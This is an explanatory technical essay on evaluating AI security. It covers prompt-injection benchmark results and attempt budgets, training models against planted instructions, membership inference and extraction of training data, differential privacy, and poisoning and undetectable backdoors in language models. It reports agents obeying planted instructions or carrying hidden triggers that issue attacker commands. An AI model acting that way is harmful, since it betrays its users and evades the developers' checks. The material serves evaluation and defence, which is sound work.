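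The tester must also define what counts as a successful attack. *MMSKILLRISK* (2026), a benchmark of agents that follow instruction packages containing tampered images, counts an attack as successful when the agent submits an unauthorised operation to one of its tools. Plans and claims to have acted don't count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol decided or tried to follow the planted instruction in 91.7% of cases, but submitted the operation in 81.5%. For the assistant, the company could separately count how often it accepts a planted instruction, how often it tries to send the mail, and how often the mail leaves the company. A rule that blocks mail to unknown addresses would improve only the last count, so the company would need the first two to see whether the model itself was getting worse.

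Counting attack successes by stage matters more when several agents are involved. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* notes that a single end-to-end rate cannot distinguish an attack that failed at the first agent from one that spread to several before being stopped. A successful attack on five agents also does not show that using five made the system more vulnerable than a single agent would be. Of 21 evaluations of attacks that could also work on a single agent, only six included that comparison.

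An agent that ignores every message would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure whether it does its job. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as email, established the practice of scoring the user's task and the attacker's goal separately. Testers need the task success rate both with and without an attack. A lower rate during an attack would reveal messages that stop the agent from working even though they fail to hijack it.

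An agent's success at the user's task is no evidence that an attack failed. Across the nine combinations of model and agent software in *MMSKILLRISK*, attacks succeeded in 43.1% of cases, and in 36.5% of cases the attack succeeded and the agent also completed the user's task. About 85% of the successful attacks therefore left the user with the result they had asked for and no obvious reason to investigate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack and the task both succeeded in 72.2% of all cases. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model judged the outcomes and the benchmark has only 108 cases.

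### Attempt budgets in developers' reports

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Several now give success rates for prompt injection at more than one limit on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan with up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, with up to 200. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which stop at 15 attempts, as do those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

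| Model and setting | Success in one attempt | Success within a larger budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 | VentureBeat |
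| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Anthropic's card | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's card | – | 27.0% within 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | – | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |

A buyer can't calculate the attack success rate over many attempts from the single-attempt rate. If attempts against Opus 4.5 were independent, a single-attempt rate of 4.7% would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are 33.6% and 63%, presumably because some goals are much harder than others. A developer therefore has to test with the number of attempts the requirement specifies.

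Attack success depends as much on the setting as on the attacker's budget. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards, according to VentureBeat, but attacks on the same model operating a graphical interface usually succeeded by the 200th attempt. Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark in the table. In coding tests where the attacker adapted to the model, its failure rate was 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards, VentureBeat reports. One explanation for the difference is the attacker's ability to adapt. OpenAI describes its version of the Gray Swan benchmark as 1,810 attacks selected from earlier competitions, which nobody had tailored to the new model.

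The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% and 27.0%, come from the same testing firm, with the same budget. The sets of attacks or the model's settings may have differed. Given this seven-point gap, comparing Opus 5's 2.0% from one card with Astra's 8.5% from the other doesn't establish that Opus 5 is four times as secure, though it may well be more secure.

Some cards report the success rate per attempt even though the attacker had many attempts. For its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded with its improved safeguards. Each result covers about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If every environment received all 100, there were about 22 to 32 environments and 31 to 45 successes. Those successes could have been spread across every environment or confined to one. The requirement for the mail assistant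 concerns goals reached within 50 attempts, so we can't tell from the 1.4% figure whether a system meets it.

Some results describe a product rather than a model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as customers receive it, with a detector that can pass suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. That test suits customers who use the product in that form, but a company that connects the model to its own software without the same safeguards needs results measured without them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but the result applies to Anthropic's own software, and 129 scenarios are too few to show that the true attack success rate is zero.

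Models are easier to compare when an independent tester applies the same rules to all of them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's public tracker, which reports how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose parameters anyone can download, had the highest, 94.3%. A difference this large would probably remain under any reasonable change to the method. The 0.2-point difference between Argon and its sister model Carbon may not be meaningful.

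None of the leading results would meet the mail company's hypothetical limit, which allows attacks to succeed on at most 1% of goals within 50 attempts. Opus 5 and Argon exceed 1% within 15 attempts, though the attack goals in those tests differ from the company's. The company would do better to keep its limit and add the block on mail to new addresses than to relax the limit.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

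Language models receive an employee's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, so developers try to teach them whose instructions to follow. One approach is an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and instructions in emails or web pages carry no authority. Developers write training examples in which a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and the target response is what the model would have written without the lower-ranking instruction. Training lowers the usual loss on that response or raises a reward for producing it. Other examples contain lower-ranking instructions that fit the task, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore everything its user asks.

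SecAlign, another method, trains on pairs of responses to a prompt x that contains a planted instruction. The wanted response, w, does the user's task, and the unwanted one, u, obeys the attacker. The loss is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(u|x) / π₀(u|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as training increases the model's preference for the wanted response over the unwanted one. Because it depends only on this relative change, the loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the unwanted one drops by a larger factor. A low loss therefore does not show that the assistant still does the user's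 task. The loss also contains no term for attacks that are missing from the training pairs.

OpenAI automates attacks by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders are rewarded for both resisting the attack and completing the original task. Without the second condition, a defender could earn full reward by refusing to do anything. As in adversarial training for images, the attacks change as the defenders improve. Here, however, a scoring program has to decide whether a failure is valid, and its mistakes can affect training. If it misses one type of leak, the defenders get no reward for preventing it.

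Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes the large gains OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, the model failed one sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. One type of attack that had worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time worked against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Scores for general capability and for refusing harmless requests did not change, which suggests that the gains did not come simply from refusing more requests.

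GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections by GPT-Red, the attacker it had trained against. If attempts were independent, GPT-Red would succeed within 15 attempts about 0.7% of the time. In the Gray Swan tests, the rate for the same model was 20% or 27%. Those tests used indirect injection, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but the 0.05% figure was still a very poor guide to how the model would do against other people's attacks.

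GPT-6 Astra is a milder example of this. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's outside benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. The measures differ, but the Gray Swan result is good evidence that the training helped, and it gives some reason to doubt the eighteenfold figure.

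Testing a new model with attacks collected against older models can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI says its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attackers trying to defeat its earlier models, so it expects those models to score badly. A new model may look better partly because nobody has yet searched for its particular weaknesses.

Developers can test a model on websites or attackers that they kept out of its training. Anthropic ran browser tests in 129 web environments that the model had not trained on, as VentureBeat notes, to check whether resistance carries over to new websites. OpenAI checked whether it carries over to a new attacker by taking half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacking model whose output it had kept out of training. OpenAI also uses held-out attackers in its conversational tests, which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. Holding out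 the attacker is the more demanding test, because a model that has only learned to recognise one attacker's habits could still resist that attacker on a new website.

Even a held-out attacker is too weak a test if it does not adapt. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers who adapt to a defence defeat most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. If the mail company fine-tunes its assistant to resist planted instructions, it should keep one group of testers away from the training examples, tell them how the defence works, and let them revise each message after they see what the assistant did. Setting aside a random tenth of the training messages would take less work, but they would share templates with the rest, and the assistant could pass by recognising those templates.

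## Measuring and limiting leakage of training data

Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant on 200,000 old messages, including a letter settling an employee's salary dispute, and the assistant then does well on new messages. That result doesn't show whether a curious colleague could extract the letter, because the company measured test loss on messages that the model had never seen and therefore can't leak.

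Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, cite a proof by Feldman that when a dataset contains many rare cases, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to be as accurate as possible. A rare training example may be the only guide to a similar example in the test set. This memorisation exposes people with unusual records the most.

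### What average accuracy hides

Membership inference reveals less than extraction does, but it is the usual test of leakage. A tester trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which kind of record it was shown. For years, researchers reported the attacker's accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%.

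*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first completely exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is useless to an attacker.

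The simplest membership inference attack predicts that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, this attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Some images are easy enough that a model has low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. The attack was reliable only at the other end of the scale, where it correctly classified all of the 1% of images with the highest loss as not in the training data.

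Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand records from outside the training set. They built a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which accounts for how easy each record is to predict. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half with the record and half without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's confidence on that record. If the target model's confidence fits the "with" curve much better than the "without" curve, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set.

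| Dataset | Loss attack: accuracy | Loss attack: true positives at 0.1% false positives | LiRA: accuracy | LiRA: true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 78.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (text) | 50.0% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

On the image datasets, LiRA is only about four percentage points more accurate than the loss attack, but it confidently identifies thousands of training records where the loss attack identifies none. High test accuracy did not protect models from LiRA, which did better at low false positive rates against CIFAR-10 models with 90% test accuracy than against ImageNet models with 65%.

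LiRA requires a lot of compute, since these results used 256 shadow models per dataset. A gap between training loss and test loss is a warning sign that takes less compute to check. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of the two losses was strongly related to LiRA's success.

### The most exposed record

The true positive rate is still an average over every example in the dataset. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure LiRA's success against each image separately. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack identified 4% of training images overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on dry land or people labelled "truck".

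They also describe an absurd "defence" that publishes whether one named person is in the dataset and reveals nothing else. With 50,000 people in the dataset, the average true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence looks excellent. Adding more people makes it look even better, although the named person is still just as exposed.

Few testers can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues plant canaries, records designed to be about as exposed as the worst real one, and measure the attack only on those. They used 500 canaries and 64 models, and included each canary in the training data of a random half of the models. For ordinary training, using images with random wrong labels as canaries gave a result close to the 99.9%. The 500 most exposed real images would have given only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

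They then retested five defences that had no formal guarantee, adapting the attacks and canaries to each. Measured leakage rose by a factor of between two and more than fifty. One defence trains its final model only on synthetic images, generated with the help of a model that has seen the private ones. It had looked like one of the most private on average, but the attack found 72.2% of its canaries. Another, HAMP, scrambles the model's confidence scores but doesn't change its answers, and an attack that used only the answers was almost three times as successful as standard LiRA. SELENA leaked 13.8% of mislabelled canaries when each had no duplicate, and 52.7% when the data could also include one. This is a bad sign for mail, where replies quote earlier messages.

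### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Papernot held up as a formal policy for privacy, protects the most exposed record as well as the average one. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M must be random, so that the same data can produce different models, and Pr is the probability over that randomness. S can be any outcome someone worries about, such as "the model completes the salary letter correctly". The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record can make the outcome more likely. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could make any difference, so the model could learn nothing from its data.

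Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one random message from the company's 200,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/200,000.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Fix an attacker, and let S be all the models that would lead that attacker to say "in". If the record was in the training data, the probability that training produces such a model is the attacker's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

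TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, and with S as the models that lead the attacker to say "out". This gives a second limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

The table shows the stricter of the two for an attacker with a 0.1% false positive rate, ignoring δ.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
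| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the first limit is 298%, which rules out nothing, and the second still allows an almost perfect attack. Both limits are upper bounds, and real attacks may fall far below them.

### One message, one person or one document

The guarantee covers one record, so the company has to decide what counts as a record. Suppose it counts each message as a record and sets ε at 1, and the employee in the dispute wrote eight messages about it. To compare a dataset that has all eight with one that has none, we have to apply the inequality eight times, which raises the factor from e¹ to e⁸. At that level the guarantee gives the employee almost no protection, even though it protects each message strongly.

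The protection that differential privacy provides depends on the unit of data it covers. Google used it from the start to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the announcement blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

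A long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document in the training mixture up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Multiplying by seven for seven copies of a sequence raises the limit on ε from 2 to 14.

Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when the data map clearly to users. Company email meets this condition because every message has a sender. But colleagues may have quoted the salary letter in their own messages, and a guarantee for everything one employee sent does not cover those copies.

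### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

1. Draw the batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
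2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σ × C to every component, and divide by the expected batch size B.
5. Adjust the parameters using the result, and add this step to the running privacy cost.

As a formula, with θ for the parameters and η for the size of the step:

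θ ← θ − η × [ clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_b) + noise ] / B

An unusual message such as the salary letter may have a far longer gradient than a routine one, and without clipping would noticeably shift the parameters towards fitting it. After clipping, the message can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise helps to hide a shift of that size. Each step still leaks a little. Privacy accounting combines the leakage from all the steps into a total ε for a chosen δ. The total rises with the number of steps, and falls with more noise or a smaller chance of inclusion. Developers can therefore choose ε first and work out how much noise they need.

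Both changes make the model worse, because clipping weakens the influence of unusual examples and noise obscures what the model learns from all of them. Developers add the noise only once to each batch's sum, so larger batches dilute it. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. It processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or roughly four passes through its 13-trillion-token dataset. Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than they would without differential privacy.

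The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the older GPT-2. These are four of its seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
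| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The largest gap is in general knowledge, which makes sense if many of the answers appear in only a few training sequences. Privacy probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

The company could instead take a model trained without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee does not cover anything the model memorised before fine-tuning. That is a serious problem for the people in the supplier's data, but it matters less for the company's own requirement, which concerns the mail used in fine-tuning.

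### Auditing

An attack can show that a training procedure leaks at least a certain amount, while a proof shows that it leaks at most a certain amount. Rearranging the first limit on membership inference turns an attack's result into a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

Suppose a tester plants canaries, and an attack finds 5% of them with a 0.1% false positive rate. Then ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. If the developer claims a proof that ε is at most 2, and the tester has run enough trials to rule out chance, either the code or the proof is wrong. If the claimed bound is 8, the results are compatible, and the true value is between 3.9 and 8.

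A gap like this can mean that the attack is weak, the proof is loose, or both. The usual proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every noisy update during training, but most real attackers see only the finished model. A wide gap is therefore common and doesn't show that anything is wrong. It also doesn't justify quoting the lower figure, since a better attack may raise it.

DP-SGD can limit leakage in practice even when its formal guarantee is meaningless. Aerni and colleagues tuned it to reach at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which took so little noise that ε was above 3,000, too high for the guarantee to mean anything. The most private of the five informal defences still leaked ten times as much, at slightly lower accuracy. A version of DP-SGD with 91% accuracy and an ε above 100 million also leaked much less than the informal defences. DP-SGD stopped giving reasonable protection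 at around 92% accuracy, which may be close to the point where the model has to memorise rare images to improve.

The size of a test also limits what it can show. With 500 canaries and 64 models, the attacker makes 16,000 guesses about canaries that were not in the training data. If the guesses were independent and every one were right, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.019% at 95% confidence. Even a perfect attack could therefore show only that ε is at least about 8.6.

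### Membership inference against language models

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA on language models. They report the attack's AUC, the probability that it scores a random training record higher than a random one from outside the training set, which is 0.5 for guessing. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset of the recommended size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable to the attack.

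The attack was stronger when the model trained on the same data more than once. With the total amount of training held constant, two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it. In another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A company that fine-tunes for several passes over a small archive may face a greater risk than the one-pass results suggest.

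The AUC is an average and has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues described, so a low value does not rule out leakage of the salary letter. Verdicts on individual records were also unstable. The attack's chance of recognising many records was close to one half, and its verdict could change with the order of the training data. A single "in" verdict from one model is therefore weak evidence that a particular message was in the training data.

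Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for attacks without shadow models. Hayes and colleagues explain that these studies used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. An attack could therefore do well by recognising which text was newer.

### Verbatim extraction

Membership inference is also a poor substitute for testing extraction. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA, a membership inference attack, most confidently classified as training data for one model. The classification was correct for 713 of them, but the researchers could not extract any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. Extracting the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

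*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common extraction test, which gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Google ran this test on VaultGemma with about a million samples and detected no memorisation, even when it counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation, though less with each generation. Finding none in a million samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million.

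A model can reproduce training text without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, with passages from articles written after its cutoff. OLMo 2 correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

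This comparison also relies on dates. If articles about new events are harder to predict than articles about old ones, the baseline is too low and memorisation looks more common than it is. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching can only be a best effort.

They also distinguish text that a model has memorised from text that an attacker could realistically extract. For each of several books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, they found a later book by the same author and noted the highest probability the model gave to any original passage in it. They counted passages in the older book as memorised if the model gave them a higher probability than that. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% allowing small differences. They found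 effectively no memorisation of another book, *Killer Instinct*. The thresholds were as low as 10⁻²⁷, and extracting even a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second.

Safeguards in commercial products do not remove the risk of leaking training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) recovered long stretches of books from four models released in 2025, although most attempts recovered at most a tenth of a book.

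The company's requirement gives a curious employee 10,000 queries, so it needs to measure what those queries could extract. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing toolkit, estimates the probability that a model produces a given text at least once in n attempts. If the company can see the probabilities its assistant gives to each token, it can calculate this without sending the queries. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a confidential passage gives the chance of producing the whole passage in one attempt. If that chance is about 0.0003, the passage has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. The result applies only to the prompt tested, and an employee might find a better one. It also doesn't account for paraphrases of the salary letter, which could still reveal the salary.

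### Choosing epsilon

No accepted table lists a suitable ε for each kind of data. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the guidelines arrange the things an evaluator should consider, and the hazards, in a "differential privacy pyramid". Biometric Update's *NIST updates differential privacy guidelines to enable more data analytics* reports that NIST considers the technology fairly mature but lacking in standards that would make it easy to adopt.

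Aerni and colleagues treat an ε of about 1 as strong and values up to 8 as moderate, and they note that some organisations have deployed systems with an ε of about 50. Yet even at ε = 8, an attacker could identify nearly every member of the training set with few false accusations without violating the guarantee, and at 50 the guarantee is practically meaningless for membership inference.

Aerni and colleagues reply that DP-SGD can be worth using even when its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful, because it leaked less than the alternatives in their tests. They note that everyday encryption also relies on methods without a full proof of security. This is a good reason to use DP-SGD, but not to advertise its ε as evidence of privacy. A company that uses DP-SGD without a useful guarantee should publish its audit results and the attacks it tried.

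The protection that a large ε guarantees also depends on how hard the secret is to guess. Suppose one training message contains a random six-digit code that appears nowhere else. Without that message, an attacker with one guess has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. At ε = 8, the message can raise that chance to at most 0.3% (again ignoring δ), which is still useful protection. A salary is much easier to guess. If an attacker would have a 2% chance of guessing it without the training data, ε = 8 sets no useful limit, while ε = 1 keeps the chance below 5.5%.

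The company should therefore decide which unit to protect and which secret matters before it chooses a value for ε. To hold ε to 1 for the whole eight-message salary dispute, simple multiplication gives an ε of 1/8 per message. The noise needed for that could easily ruin an assistant fine-tuned on only 200,000 messages. Leaving salary correspondence out of the fine-tuning data would harm the assistant less, provided the company can find all of it, including copies quoted in replies.

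## Tampered training data and hidden triggers

The company's mail filter could contain a backdoor and still classify 98.8% of the 10,000 held-out messages correctly. If none of those messages contains the secret phrase that lets mail through, the backdoor has no effect on the result. Even if one phishing message contained it, accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the problem for customers who pay someone else to train a model. They built networks, including a handwritten-digit classifier, that performed as well as the best available on the customer's training and validation examples but misbehaved on inputs the attacker had chosen. More validation data of the same kind would not have revealed the misbehavior, because the customer didn't know which inputs to include.

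### Clean accuracy and attack success

Researchers usually describe a backdoor with two numbers:

clean accuracy = share of ordinary inputs on which the model behaves correctly

attack success rate = share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants

An effective backdoor scores high on both. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. It was high for their backdoors, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would usually have seen normal behavior.

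Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger, but the company would have to search for it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all on a single message would take about 32 years at 1,000 tries per second. The trigger might also be a writing style or a topic.

The company can plant triggers in trial retrainings of the filter and measure the attack success rate. This tests its poisoning requirement, but not whether the assistant had a backdoor when it was delivered.

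### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed safer. Souly and colleagues (led from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

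The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smallest sizes, the researchers also tried half and double the standard amount of text. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

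According to Anthropic, 100 poisoned documents did not reliably backdoor any of the models, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

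A percentage of the data is therefore the wrong unit for a limit on poisoning. Suppose a developer promises that at most 0.001% of the training text is poisoned. At the study's average document length, that allows about 70 poisoned documents for the smallest model, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest model, it allows about 1,550, six times the number that succeeded. The company's requirement avoids this problem by setting the attacker's limit at 200 false reports per training round, however much mail the filter learns from.

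But 250 is not a universal threshold. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or affect code. The study also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly as training continued on clean text.

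Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps with models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the initial training text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues computer commands. The backdoor, which made the agent issue an attacker's command, survived the clean training. With 0.1% of the initial text poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after initial training and an unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

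This backdoor needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish one. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. A poisoning budget should therefore specify the event it covers as well as the number of records. Developers should also limit how much text each source can contribute, because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker who is guaranteed one web page in the training data could make that page longer.

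### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If the attacker trains the model, testing may be unable to find the backdoor, even in principle. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only someone with a secret key can produce.

An attacker can turn any model into one that behaves normally unless the input carries a valid hidden signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see a difference. Forging one takes around 2¹²⁸ steps for a signature scheme of ordinary strength, or about 10²² years at a billion steps per second.

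An auditor who could read the model's parameters might still find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result for a narrower class of models, which apply random transformations to the input and learn only how to combine the outputs. An attacker who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in certain such models. No efficient test can then detect the backdoor, even with full access to the parameters and the training data.

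These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which nobody has proved, though much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. The proofs also assume that the attacker carries out the training or controls its randomness, which a supplier can do but someone who only posts text on the internet cannot. The stronger result does not show that someone with the parameters of a current language model would be unable to find a backdoor in it.

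Defenders are better off when the attacker can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. For such a backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs during training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible to reconstruct.

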